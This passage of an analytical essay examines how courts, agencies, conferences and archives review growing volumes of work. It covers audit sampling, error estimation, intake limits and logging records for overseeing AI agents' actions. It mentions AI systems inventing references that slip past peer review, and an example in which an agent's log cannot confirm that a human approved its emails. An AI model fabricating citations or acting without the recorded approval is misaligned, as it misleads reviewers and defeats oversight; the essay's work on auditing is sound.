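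His practical prediction did not come true. Lawyers have been free to cite new unpublished decisions since 2007, but the decisions did not get longer. Judges may have kept some of them bare so that there would be nothing to cite, but citation remained rare anyway. Brown and colleagues counted about thirty citations of published opinions for each citation of an unpublished one.

The argument about precedent holds up better. A court should be able to explain a result to the parties without binding itself in later cases. Kozinski described the unpublished decision as a letter telling the parties that the court had thought about their case and understood the issues. Edgerton's decision fits that description in a few paragraphs, but Perry's does not because it never mentions the issues. Kozinski's defence therefore supports short decisions that give a specific answer, which is close to what McAlister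 recommends, but it does little to justify the stock phrases.

### A minimum record for AI review

An AI agent may propose hundreds of actions in a week, and nobody will write even a memo decision for each one. But software can record much of what a court would have to write by hand. Five entries would be enough to reconstruct most reviews. The examples here are for an agent's change to a program.

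| Entry | Example | What an auditor could find out |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer read | The exact version of the change and its tests, but not the payment code that depends on it | Whether a later fault lay in something the reviewer never opened |
| Who reviewed it, or which model | A named programmer, after a first reading by a model whose version and instructions are on file | Whether one person or model version misses more than others, and whether two apparently separate reviews came from the same model |
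| How long it took | 40 seconds for 600 changed lines | Whether anyone could have read the item in that time |
| Which checks ran | All tests passed, security scan timed out | Whether a check failed, never finished or could not have caught the fault |
| Why the item passed | "Changes only the wording of an error message" | Whether that was true |

The first entry has to be exact. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records an agent's call to a database but leaves out the query and the data that came back, so nobody can tell what the call did. The entry for time is useful only for identifying rushed reviews. Forty seconds is good evidence that nobody read 600 lines, but forty minutes may include time the programmer spent away from the code.

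Who writes the record also matters. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one email in the chat window, but the firm's policy requires an approval on a separate server that issues permissions, and that server has none for this email. The mail system shows that the email was sent. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false. If the server's log for that hour were missing, nobody could tell whether the claim was true.

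Zhao notes that a digital signature can show that nobody altered the entries in a log, but not that the log contains every action. The missing court decisions also illustrate this distinction. To show that a log is complete, an auditor needs a second record that the agent does not write, such as the mail system's list of deliveries. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. It does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

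*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes that when a person corrects an agent's draft before approving it, the record should keep the original, the changes and the reason for them. It would also show whether the person improved the wording or made a different decision. A company could then count corrected drafts separately from those approved unchanged. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that any record describing something as "verified" should state who or what verified it, on what evidence, how independent the checker was from the agent, and when the checking stopped.

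The reason for passing an item is the only entry that takes a person's time. At 20 seconds each, writing reasons for 500 actions a week would take nearly three hours, and people would soon paste in the same sentence. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) avoids this by requiring a written justification only when an action is severe, hard to undo or affects customers. Easily reversible work goes ahead without approval, and the system logs why it put each action in its category. An auditor could use that log to check how the system categorized actions as well as how people reviewed them. The log could also include the rule that allowed an action to skip approval and the date that rule expires.

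An AI reviewer can easily write a fluent reason for every item, so the reason is much weaker evidence of care than a judge's opinion used to be. It is still useful if it contains a claim that someone can check against the other entries. For example, "changes only the wording of an error message" is plainly false if the change also altered how the program handles refunds. "No problems found" is less useful because it would fit any item.

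## Testing the fast track for missed errors

A good record can show that a reviewer spent forty seconds on a code change, but not whether the change had a fault. Somebody has to review the change again to find that out. Reviewers reverse or reject very few items on the fast track. This can be because few items warrant it or because the review is weak, but an institution may see the low rate and find little reason to review items again.

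### Weak cases or weak review

Immigration appeals show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. *Big Law's Immigration Advocates*, by Krishnan, Riley and Dias, compares immigrants represented by lawyers from the 200 highest-revenue American firms, usually without charge, with immigrants who had other lawyers. During the first Trump administration, the large-firm lawyers won 40.7% of their cases in the federal appeals courts, compared with 14.5% for the other lawyers. Under President Obama, the figures were 44.6% and 13.4%.

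The Practice's *Big Law's Immigration Advocates* (2024), a shorter version of the study, reports 241 cases for the large firms and 5,663 for everyone else during the Trump years. If the other lawyers had won as often as the large firms, they would have won about 2,300 cases instead of 820. That difference could mean that judges missed nearly 1,500 errors because no lawyer pointed them out well enough. But the large firms chose their cases, so the true number could also be close to zero.

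These firms don't depend on fees from immigrants, and some employ a director who picks the appeals with a realistic chance. Many of their clients come from advocacy groups and law school clinics, which may already have done some sorting. A lawyer working alone often has to accept a client who can pay, even if the case is weak. The 5,663 cases therefore probably included many more hopeless ones.

Selection may not explain the whole gap. The 22 lawyers whom Krishnan and colleagues interviewed also mentioned specialists in appeals, colleagues who help rehearse an argument, and former law clerks who know how the judges think. If better arguments won some of the 241 cases, then some of the 5,663 probably contained errors that the judges did not find on their own, though the win rates can't show how many.

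For the same reason, comparing reversal rates on a court's two tracks can't show whether the fast track misses errors. Staff put appeals on the fast track because they look weak, so those appeals should succeed less often even if the judges read them carefully.

### Drawing an audit sample

An audit sample avoids the selection problem. The institution draws items at random from everything the fast track has passed, including any that no reviewer opened, and gives them full review. The second reviewers should not know the first result, because people are likely to pass an item if they know a colleague has passed it. The easiest way to hide the result is to remove the earlier decision and any staff draft from the file, then mix the audit items into the full track's ordinary work. The institution can then estimate how many faulty items the fast track passed by multiplying the share of faulty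 items in the sample by the total number of items passed. It should report a range with the estimate, because another random draw would have given a different estimate.

The range matters a great deal when faults are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 items, a good screen left 20 faulty items among the 8,000 on the fast track, or 0.25%. If p is the share of faulty items and n is the number audited, the chance of drawing no faulty item at all is

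(1 − p)^n

At 30 minutes each, auditing 300 items takes 150 hours, and the chance of drawing no faulty items is 0.9975^300, or about 47%. A 95% chance of drawing at least one takes about 1,200 items, or 600 hours. The institution in the example spends only about 1,270 hours on all its reviewing.

| Items audited | Hours | Chance of drawing a faulty item, good screen (20 in 8,000) | Chance of drawing a faulty item, random sorting (80 in 8,000) |
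|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 22% | 63% |
| 300 | 150 | 53% | 95% |
| 600 | 300 | 78% | Over 99% |
| 1,200 | 600 | 95% | Over 99% |

A small audit is still worth doing because it can detect a screen that has failed badly. If the screen sorted no better than chance, the fast track would contain 80 faulty items, and an audit of 300 items would draw at least one of them 95% of the time. Finding none in 300 is fairly good evidence that the screen works better than chance, but it doesn't show how much better. This matches the rule of thumb that, after n items without a fault, the true fault rate is probably below 3/n, which here is 1%, or 80 items.

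Estimating how many errors the fast track missed is harder than detecting that it missed some. An audit of 1,200 items would typically include three faulty ones. This gives the correct estimate of 20 for the whole fast track, but the 95% range is about 4 to 58. The auditors will also miss some faults, since full review finds only 90% of them in the example.

An institution can spread the work over a year by auditing 100 items a month, which takes 50 hours, and then adding up the results. Adding them up assumes that neither the screen nor the submissions changed much during the year, which may be doubtful if submitters use AI models that improve every few months.

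### Cheaper designs

One way to save time is to audit more heavily where a missed error would do the most harm. Suppose 1,000 of the 8,000 items could cause serious damage, and these include 12 of the 20 faulty ones. If all 300 audits went to this group, the sample would include at least one faulty item more than 95% of the time. But submitters might learn that nobody audits the other 7,000, so it would be safer to take, say, 240 from the risky group and 60 from the rest.

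The institution must then calculate each group's total separately. Three faults among the 240 items sampled from the risky group suggest 12 or 13 in that whole group (1,000 × 3/240). Applying a rate of 3/300 to all 8,000 items would give 80, which is far too many. This design makes the estimate for the other group very rough, because a single fault among its 60 sampled items would stand for about 117 on the fast track.

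Planting items with known faults in the fast track directly measures how often reviewers catch them. Fifty planted items take only 100 minutes to review at two minutes each. If reviewers catch five of the 50, their catch rate is about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 22%. Dividing the number of real faults they caught by this rate gives a rough estimate of the total, so catching two real faults suggests there were about 20.

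Planted faults have to resemble real ones, but the people who invent them will tend to copy faults that somebody has already caught. In the Norwegian mammography study, the AI system scored much better on cancers that radiologists had found than on those that came to light later, and a test with planted faults could similarly make reviewers look better than they are. Naito also cites research showing that people are especially likely to miss things that rarely occur. Planting many faults makes faults less rare, so the test may improve the performance it is supposed to measure. Someone also has to make sure that a planted fault in a code change never reaches the working software if the reviewer approves the change.

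In double review, two people check the same items without seeing each other's results. If the first finds a faults, the second finds b, and c of these are the same, the total number is roughly

a × b / c

Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one reviewer finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with six in common, the estimate is 20 faults in total. The reviewers have found 16 between them, so about four remain. The formula assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to catch a fault the first one caught than any other fault. In practice, faults vary in difficulty and both reviewers tend to catch the easy ones, which makes the number in common too high and the estimate too low. The problem is worse with two AI reviewers, because their findings overlap more than people's do.

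### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, a United States government body, drew random samples of its own decisions for years, and the results show what can go wrong even when the sampling is sound. The board hears cases from veterans who have been refused benefits, mostly disability payments. *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (Stanford News, 2019) reports that the board had about 90 judges, who historically decided some 50,000 cases a year, and a backlog of more than 425,000 cases. Veterans who lose can appeal to a separate court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims.

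Under a program that began in 1998, the Board randomly selected about 5% of its judges' draft decisions. A team of staff attorneys read each draft before the Board issued it. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it. The program was supposed to measure the Board's accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that the court reversed or sent back.

Because the draw was random, researchers could compare the decisions that got this extra review with those that did not. David Ames, who had headed the Board's quality office, made this comparison with Handan-Nader and other colleagues in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), using more than 500,000 cases. They found that the reviewed decisions fared no better in court than the others. A companion paper, *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019), reported that the estimates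 were precise, so a shortage of data does not explain the lack of an appreciable effect.

If judges wrote all their drafts more carefully because any draft might be reviewed, both groups would have improved equally and the comparison would have missed the benefit. The court's treatment of the Board's decisions gives little sign that this happened.

The Board told Congress and the public that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. When veterans appealed decisions that the quality team had passed as free of error, the court sent nearly three quarters of them back. The two figures can be consistent. If veterans appealed 8% of decisions and the court returned three quarters of those, it would return 6% of all decisions, which fits an accuracy rate of 94%. The Board's figure is harder to reconcile with a comparison of the same decisions in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans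 suffer*, an article by two of the researchers, which reports that the quality team identified defective reasoning at one sixth of the court's rate.

GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) describes how the Board was still counting errors several years later. Its attorneys looked only for "undebatable" errors, and they could report one to the judge only if most of them and their chief agreed. The judge could ignore the report, and the Board did not check whether judges corrected the errors. In fiscal 2022, the attorneys found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they sampled under the newer of the Board's two appeals procedures, for an accuracy rate of 91.9%. Over four fiscal years, the court sent back at least part of more than 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed.

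The arithmetic of the sample was fine. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With the Board's assumed accuracy of 90% and a monthly sample of 137 cases, this formula gives the margin of error the Board intended, five percentage points. But it covers only random sampling error, not the possibility that the auditors apply a much more forgiving standard than the court does. Increasing the sample size would not have corrected that.

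Board officials reasonably objected to judging decisions by whether the court returned them. About three quarters of the reasons for returning cases concerned inadequate explanations, and the officials told GAO that this standard is subjective. The parties also agree to many of these returns in mediation, without a judge examining the case. A returned decision may therefore have had the right result. But the program failed at its stated purpose, which was to reduce returns from the court.

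Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the program was probably ineffective by design, because finding more errors would have lowered the accuracy rate the Board wanted to report. Ames told Stanford News that talented attorneys had spent their time producing "an essentially arbitrary number". In 2018 the Board decided 62% more cases than the year before and still reported 94% accuracy. A rate based on so narrow a definition of error would probably not have revealed a decline in quality, though the judges may have found a way to work much faster without making more mistakes.

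GAO reports that the Board now gives judges ten days to say whether they will correct an error and has a second official check the calculations. The Board still refuses to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, because it thinks this could interfere with their independence.

### Errors in both directions

Appeals mainly reveal errors that hurt the person appealing. A veteran who wrongly receives a benefit has no reason to appeal, so people running a program to reduce the number of cases the court sends back have little reason to look for such errors. An audit can correct this imbalance only if the auditors sample both grants and denials and examine them equally closely.

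The Social Security Administration's reviews of its disability judges did not always meet that condition. An early GAO report found that the agency's quality sample excluded any decision that had gone to its Appeals Council, the next level of review. The report warned that the remaining decisions might not represent all decisions. Because claimants normally appeal when they have lost, the excluded cases must have been mostly denials, and the sample probably understated how often judges wrongly refused benefits.

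Later the agency did check both approvals and denials, at least formally. NBER's *Appellate Judges and the Declining Rate of SSDI Approvals* (2024) reports that it searched for judges who misapplied its policies and for "outliers" who granted or denied almost every claim. But the public pressure was mostly about approvals. After a 2011 newspaper profile of a judge who approved nearly everyone, critics complained that approval rates were too high, and a congressional subcommittee held a hearing.

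Between 2008 and 2014 the judges' approval rate fell from over 70% to around 50%. The economists Hilary Hoynes, Nicole Maestas and Alexander Strand attribute about a third of the fall to new judges and new training. The judges may have stopped granting weak claims or begun to refuse good ones. We can't tell which from the approval rate alone, just as we couldn't judge the decisions made during the surge from the reversal rate. Finding out would take a similar blind rereading of old cases, both grants and denials.

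By 2016 the agency had five kinds of quality review. GAO's *Social Security Disability* reports that the agency spent at least $11 million on them that year but had never evaluated whether they worked. The agency also cut back two of the five in 2016 because it needed the staff to speed up decisions. An overloaded institution can easily give up audits because nobody is waiting for the results, but missed errors are most likely to increase when it is overloaded.

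### Invented references in accepted papers

Scientific papers provide an easy way to test whether reviewers overlook a particular fault. AI systems sometimes cite works that do not exist. If such a citation appears in a published paper, the reviewers have missed an error that anyone can find afterwards by looking up the reference.

The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that GPTZero, an AI detection company, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025 and found at least 100 invented references in 51 of them, or about 1%. Each paper had gone to between three and five expert reviewers, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026).

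Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report a higher figure than GPTZero's in *Phantom References*. Their program looked up every reference in several databases and searched the web for those it could not find. They counted a reference only if the work did not exist or its list of authors was substantially wrong. In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two such references. Counting references with wrong authors may explain part of the difference.

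In one large scan, the check cost about four cents a paper. At that price, checking all 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS would cost a little over $200, so there is no need to sample them. The check is this cheap because it only looks for invented references, which doesn't establish whether a paper's results are correct.

The programs that look for invented references also make mistakes. In January 2026 a study by Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. After a reader asked about the figures, İlter repeated the audit and withdrew the result in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The first program had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text made real identifiers look false. Working from the papers' source files, İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14% (95% range 0.08% to 0.25%). None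 of the references that the first audit had called phantoms turned out to be fabricated. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the first program had extracted no citations.

The new program also needed a human reader's help. Its first automatic pass flagged 49 references, including only five of the 13. It missed the other eight because they closely resembled real works. One reference had a real paper's identifier but an invented list of authors, so looking up the identifier would have seemed to confirm it.

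Other studies report similar false alarms. When *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) rechecked 75 citations that its program had classed as invented, eight were real. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined papers on computing education and found that most suspicious references were ordinary mistakes or legitimate variants, although 30 references across 14 papers were invented. False alarms matter more when the fault is rare. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of sound references would have produced about 90 false alarms in İlter's collection, which contained 13 real cases.

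An untraceable reference does not prove that the author used AI. *GhostCite* (2026) found one in a 2022 USENIX Security paper, whose authors could not have used ChatGPT because it was released after the conference. This makes no difference when judging the reviewers, who should have noticed the reference whoever invented it.

Scans of accepted papers show that reviewers miss some invented references, but not what share they catch. To calculate that share, someone would have to scan submissions as they arrive and then check which invented references the reviewers questioned. Fortune (2026) reports that the ICLR conference has hired GPTZero to check submissions during review. If ICLR recorded reviewers' objections to references before showing them GPTZero's results, it could measure their catch rate with little extra work.

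### Two committees for the same papers

Most faults in a paper are harder to verify than a reference, so conferences have tested their reviewers by having papers reviewed twice. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran NeurIPS that year, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%, and each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees that each accepted slightly under a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%. The conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, and the two sets of reviewers disagreed on 23% of the papers.

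If each paper has one right decision, one committee must be wrong whenever the two disagree. The committees disagreed on 26% of papers in 2014, so their average error rate was at least half that, or 13%. Some borderline papers may have no single right decision, and disagreement on those shows how much depended on luck.

Agreement between the committees doesn't set a corresponding maximum on errors, because both can be wrong about the same paper. Two committees that approved every paper would always agree, however many errors they missed. All the reviewers of the 51 papers GPTZero flagged could see the invented references, and the papers still passed review.

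The same problem limits a proposal in Laqueur and Copus's *Machines Finding Injustice* to find questionable legal decisions with a statistical model. The model predicts how a case would normally be decided, and a court reviews the decisions that differ most from the prediction. This could help an overloaded court find a judge who treats people unusually harshly. But if most judges make the same mistake, the model will learn it and flag the few correct decisions. To catch a shared mistake, the court needs evidence from outside its own past decisions, such as the DNA test that cleared Nathan Brown after the Louisiana court had turned him down twice.

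## Limiting intake and adding capacity

When an audit shows that the fast track misses too many faults, an institution can accept fewer items or find more time to review them. Courts have limited their intake for decades. In 2026, several conferences, an archive of scientific papers and a large software company also limited theirs.

### How courts keep cases out

A court or agency can charge a fee, such as the $900 the Board of Immigration Appeals charges for an appeal. It can also tell its clerk to refuse papers from someone who has abused the process, or require permission to appeal, so that a judge first decides whether the case deserves a hearing. Requiring permission saves time only if judges spend much less time on the request than they would on the appeal, so it carries the same risk as a fast track. For example, the Eleventh Circuit denied Welch permission to appeal, but the Supreme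 Court later accepted his argument.

The largest American experiment with limiting intake involved lawsuits by prisoners. Schlanger (2003), in *Inmate Litigation*, counted about 40,000 new federal lawsuits by prisoners in 1995, nearly a fifth of all federal civil cases. Fewer than 15% succeeded. The next year Congress passed the Prison Litigation Reform Act, which limited these lawsuits through several rule changes.

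- Prisoners must complete the prison's own grievance procedure, without mistakes, before they sue.
- Even the poorest must pay the filing fee, which was $350 by 2015.
- A prisoner who has had three cases dismissed as frivolous, malicious or legally insufficient must pay the whole fee in advance, unless in imminent danger of serious injury.
- Prisoners cannot sue over mental or emotional injury alone, without a physical injury.
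- When prisoners win, the defendant pays less towards their lawyers' fees.

*Trends in Prisoner Litigation, as the PLRA Enters Adulthood* (Schlanger, 2015) follows the results up to 2012. In these figures, a success is a win, a settlement or a voluntary dismissal (which often means a settlement). The last column is the success rate multiplied by the number of judgments.

| Fiscal year | Suits filed | Suits per 1,000 prisoners | Success rate | Approximate successes |
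|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 39,053 | 24.6 | 13.7% | 5,350 |
| 1997 | 26,095 | 15.1 | 13.2% | 4,430 |
| 2006 | 22,469 | 9.9 | 8.4% | 1,950 |
| 2012 | 22,662 | 10.2 | 11.1% | 2,490 |

The Act reduced the load. Filings fell by a third in two years and stayed low while the number of prisoners grew by 40%.

It is much harder to say whether the remaining cases were stronger. If the Act had kept out only suits that were going to lose, there would still have been about 5,350 successes in 2012, and the success rate would have risen to about 24%. Instead, successes fell by more than half. Some good suits may never have reached the courts. But the Act also made suits harder to win, because judges now had to dismiss a case if the prisoner had made a mistake in the grievance procedure. The success rate had also been falling since 1992, before the Act. For these reasons, we can't use the success rate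 to judge how good the remaining cases were.

The later suits were certainly less well prepared. Prisoners had no lawyer in 83% of the suits that ended in 1996, most of which predated the Act, and in 95% of those that ended in 2012. There is also little sign that judges spent the time they saved on the prisoners who still sued. The share of judgments that followed a trial fell from 2.5% in 1995 to 1.3% in 2012, though trials may have become rarer for other reasons.

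A flat fee excludes people with small claims, even sound ones. In 2012 the median award to a prisoner who won at trial was $1,525, so the $350 fee was a large part of what most could hope to win. *Slamming the Courthouse Door* (Fenster and Schlanger, 2021) argues for repealing the Act, partly because poor people outside prison don't have to pay these fees. The grievance rule has a different flaw. Prisoners must first complete a procedure run by the prison they want to sue, so a potential defendant controls part of the court's intake.

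The same federal rules also had very different effects from state to state. In Iowa, filings fell from 102 to 12.5 per 1,000 prisoners. California's rate hardly changed, and New York's rose slightly. Schlanger could not explain the differences, so the effect of a similar limit would probably be hard to predict.

### Two appeals courts on AI-written filings

In September 2026, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal complained of "AI slop" in a lawyer's motion. The judges considered referring the lawyer to the state bar for discipline and warned that busy courts "can drown in a flood of filings" (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). The lawyer denied using AI to write court documents.

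Two months later the same court went further with a disbarred lawyer who was representing himself. He had filed more than 70 documents in a trial court since April 2025, many of them AI-generated. According to *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026), the judges told the clerk to reject his further filings unless a lawyer in good standing signed them.

A lawyer's signature is a sensible test because the lawyer who signs could lose their licence over a bad filing. It isn't a guarantee, since the September case also involved a licensed lawyer. The requirement may also shut the man out if he later has a sound argument but no lawyer will take him on. Most importantly, an order like this removes only one source of work, and seventy documents in nineteen months is fewer than four a month. If a thousand people each used AI to write one rambling complaint, none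 of them would have done enough to justify such an order.

In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal warned that judges will not always have time to explain at length why an AI-generated argument is baseless. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) describes her ruling, which called judges "a limited human resource." The case involved a man without a lawyer who had used AI to prepare his submissions. The court will still accept such submissions, but the people who file them may get shorter answers. American appeals courts saved time in the same way with their unpublished decisions.

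### Limits on each author

Scientific venues have mostly limited how much each person can submit. If each of P people may submit at most n items, the total can't exceed

V ≤ n × P

This controls the load only if P stays about the same. AI makes it easier for new people to submit, so P can grow even if everyone obeys the limit.

arXiv, an archive where researchers post papers before peer review, has run into this problem. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced that from October 1 each person could submit at most two papers a month. In September arXiv had received 40,363 submissions, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, which led to almost 9,000 requests for help. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. 闻乐 (2026), in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, adds that a rejected paper still counts towards the limit because moderators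 have already spent time on it.

Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with an average monthly rise of just under 3% over the previous two years. Single months vary, and the total might have been higher without the limit. But about 21,000 people submitting two papers each could produce that total without breaking the rule.

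The limit is also easy to avoid. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large groups can take turns submitting. Five colleagues could post ten joint papers a month. A researcher who works alone and finishes three good papers at once has to hold one back until the next month, which could matter if someone else is about to announce the same result.

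ICLR limited each author to 20 papers for its 2027 conference, a number that fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded the year before. A second rule allows each author to submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. In 2026 about 20% of papers had no such author. ICLR's organizers rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by committee members, though they thought many of the accepted ones were excellent. CVPR, a computer vision conference, has adopted a similar rule for 2027, along with a general limit of 25 papers per author.

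This rule only loosely links the number of papers to the number of people who can review them. If a paper needs four reviews, someone who submits 20 papers creates a need for 80 reviews, while ICLR's reviewers wrote about four each in 2026. Its effect that year would also have been small, at most 8% of all submissions, because only about 40% of the papers without a qualified reviewer came from authors who had submitted more than one.

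The people the rule excludes include scientists established in other fields and beginners with several good papers to resubmit. The obvious way around it is to offer a qualified researcher authorship for no work. ICLR's organizers admit that the rule encourages such "gift authorships". The limit of 20 papers is partly meant to stop one person from selling or giving away hundreds of gift authorships.

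### Making authors show that they understand their work

For its 2027 meeting, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets each author appear on at most five papers. It also requires authors to give their names, let the conference post their papers publicly, and record a video explaining each paper. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee writes that AI lets people solve important problems without understanding them, and that such authors would give poor talks and could not answer questions.

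STOC's committee had received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years. It expected between 1,200 and 1,600 under its new rules, and many more without them. Just after the deadline in November, STOC's public list had 1,665 papers, or about 17 for each of the 99 committee members, compared with eight before. Submissions had grown by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two related conferences with earlier deadlines. STOC's roughly doubled despite the new rules, though the rules may still have discouraged some authors.

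The list may shrink, because authors had two more weeks to upload their videos, and the committee treats any paper without one as withdrawn. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for 20 to 30 minutes with at least one author visible. Watching all 1,665 would take nearly 700 hours, but reviewers don't have to watch any. The video therefore takes up authors' time without necessarily taking up reviewers' time, as a limit on intake should.

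Reviewers may also wrongly reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering the mathematics. A nervous speaker, or one with weak English, could have a correct and important paper rejected. STOC's call for papers lets authors ask the chair for an exception. A well-rehearsed author, on the other hand, could read out an explanation that AI wrote. Answers to ten minutes of live questions would be harder to fake. If one committee member asked the questions for each paper, this would take about 280 hours in total, or just under three hours per member.

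NeurIPS (2026) asked for a different kind of evidence in its 2026 position paper track. The Pangram detector flagged 273 of 969 submissions as substantially AI-written, and authors had to supply an audit trail for papers with significant AI involvement, showing that they had followed the conference's policy. An honest author who kept no earlier drafts may struggle to do this. An AI system that can write the paper can probably also write plausible drafts of it, so an audit trail is better evidence when someone else's software recorded it while the paper was being written.

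An institution can also punish authors afterwards. In May 2026 arXiv announced one-year bans for clear signs of unchecked AI writing, including invented references. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) quotes doubts that anyone could enforce this at arXiv's scale. Those doubts may be too strong for references alone, since checking October's submissions would cost about $1,700 at one large scan's rate of four cents a paper. Having a person confirm each suspicious reference before a ban would cost more, because the programs raise many false alarms.

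### Closing the door

The quickest way to limit intake is to stop accepting a whole type of item. SocArXiv, a social science archive, turned away papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Cohen (2026), its director, writes that the pause was meant to relieve moderators and give them time to write a policy. They still accepted some studies of AI in society case by case, so someone had to judge which papers qualified.

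Google pays outsiders who report security flaws in its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. On October 1, 2026, it stopped taking reports of flaws in the products themselves because of automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google promised an update in early 2027. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*, notes that Google had warned of the surge in March, in a year when it was also praising AI for finding real flaws.

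Even if most reports are invalid, some are valid, and a flaw that nobody reports stays in the software until Google or an attacker finds it. Google has tried to limit this harm by directing researchers to its other programs, one of which pays for improvements to the code instead of reports. Paying for improvements may be the better long-term design, because a fix takes more work to prepare than a report and is easier to test. However, it excludes people who can find a flaw but can't fix it, and a careless fix can introduce a new flaw.

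### Naito's score, cap and waiting room

Limits on the number of items leave people free to make each item longer. Naito expects this to happen quickly with AI, because a patent application with more claims or a paper with more experiments has a better chance of success and takes little extra work to write. V then stays fixed while L rises. The proposal in *Flow-by-Flow* is meant to control the whole load, V × L, without anyone having to judge an item's content before review.

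It starts with a score based on things that a computer can count, such as pages, claims and references. Each count is divided by the median for past items in the same field, ideally from before generative AI. If the results are x₁, x₂ and so on, and w₁, w₂ are weights, the score is

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

If all the weights are 1, an application with twice the median number of claims, four times the median number of pages and half the median number of references scores 2 × 4 × 1 = 8. The short reference list doesn't lower the score, because any count below the median is treated as equal to the median. Without that rule, an applicant could offset a very long description by leaving out a few references. An institution would set the weights by comparing scores with the time its reviewers took.

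Next, the institution caps the total time its reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week. Reviewers check each item to the required depth and carry unfinished work over to the next week, so they don't have to hurry even if the score is badly wrong. Items that score below a threshold join the queue directly, as long as the submitter has not used up a personal allowance.

Anyone else can still submit but has to wait in person at an office that checks their identity at the beginning and end. The wait is a base time multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold. With a threshold of 2 and a base time of two hours, the application that scored 8 would require a wait of 2 × (8/2) = 8 hours. The submitter then gets a code for submitting one item. Although AI can write 100,000 applications in an afternoon, submitting them all would require 100,000 of these waits.

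Naito chose waiting over fees because a fee high enough to trouble a rich company would exclude most other people. But a company can pay people to wait. Let p be what the submitter expects to gain, c the cost of preparing the item, w the hourly cost of the person who waits, h the hours of waiting and k the cost of arranging it. Submitting is worthwhile if

p > c + w × h + k

If an item is worth 10,000 and waiting costs 30 an hour, only a wait of more than 333 hours would deter the company. Waiting therefore stops bulk submissions that are each worth little, but only burdens valuable ones. It is hardest on disabled people, those who live far away and those who can't miss a day's work. Naito accepts these objections and does not recommend the waiting room as it stands, but offers it to show that some mechanism could meet the requirements and hopes that someone will find a kinder one.

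The score can penalize an item that is long for good reason. Authors who report every check they ran would score worse than authors who left them out. AI is also good at rewriting a text to fit a limit, so people will learn to fit the same amount of review work into fewer pages. Naito tested the design in a simulation with assumed growth rates. Compared with hiring alone, the design delayed overload by a median of three years, from year five to year eight. If submitters learned to defeat the score within about six years, the design usually brought no delay.

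A cap on reviewers' hours does not shorten the queue either. If demand keeps growing, the institution has to admit a shrinking share of it, hold a lottery or let people wait longer. In the simulation, half of all demand exceeded capacity after ten years even with the full design, compared with 82% with hiring alone. The advantage of a cap is that the excess demand forms a queue everyone can see, instead of leading to hurried reviews that are hard to detect.

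Public institutions would also face legal obstacles. In 2007 the US patent office limited applicants to 25 claims as of right. Opponents challenged the rule in court, and the office withdrew it two years later. Naito suggests that journals and private platforms should try limits, scores and caps first.

### More reviewers and AI assistance

Adding reviewers avoids turning submitters away, and the extra time it gives each reviewer can change decisions, as it did for the Israeli judges whose caseloads fell. But STOC would need about 206 committee members instead of 99 to keep the number of papers per member at last year's level, and a committee that size would find it harder to discuss papers together or apply one standard. ICLR's organizers add that a fast-growing field has many more newcomers than experts. Newcomers can review, but they are more likely than experts to miss common experimental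 mistakes or misjudge whether a result is new.

Hiring is also slow compared with the recent growth in submissions. STOC's committee reports that ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as for 2026. At that rate, doubling the number of reviewers would offset less than eight months of growth, compared with 2.6 years at 30% growth.

AI assistance adds capacity sooner. A tool that halves the time a reviewer needs raises the coverage ratio as much as doubling the staff would, at a small fraction of the cost. STOC posts submissions publicly partly so that reviewers can use AI without breaking confidentiality. However, reviewers who rely on the same system may share its mistakes.

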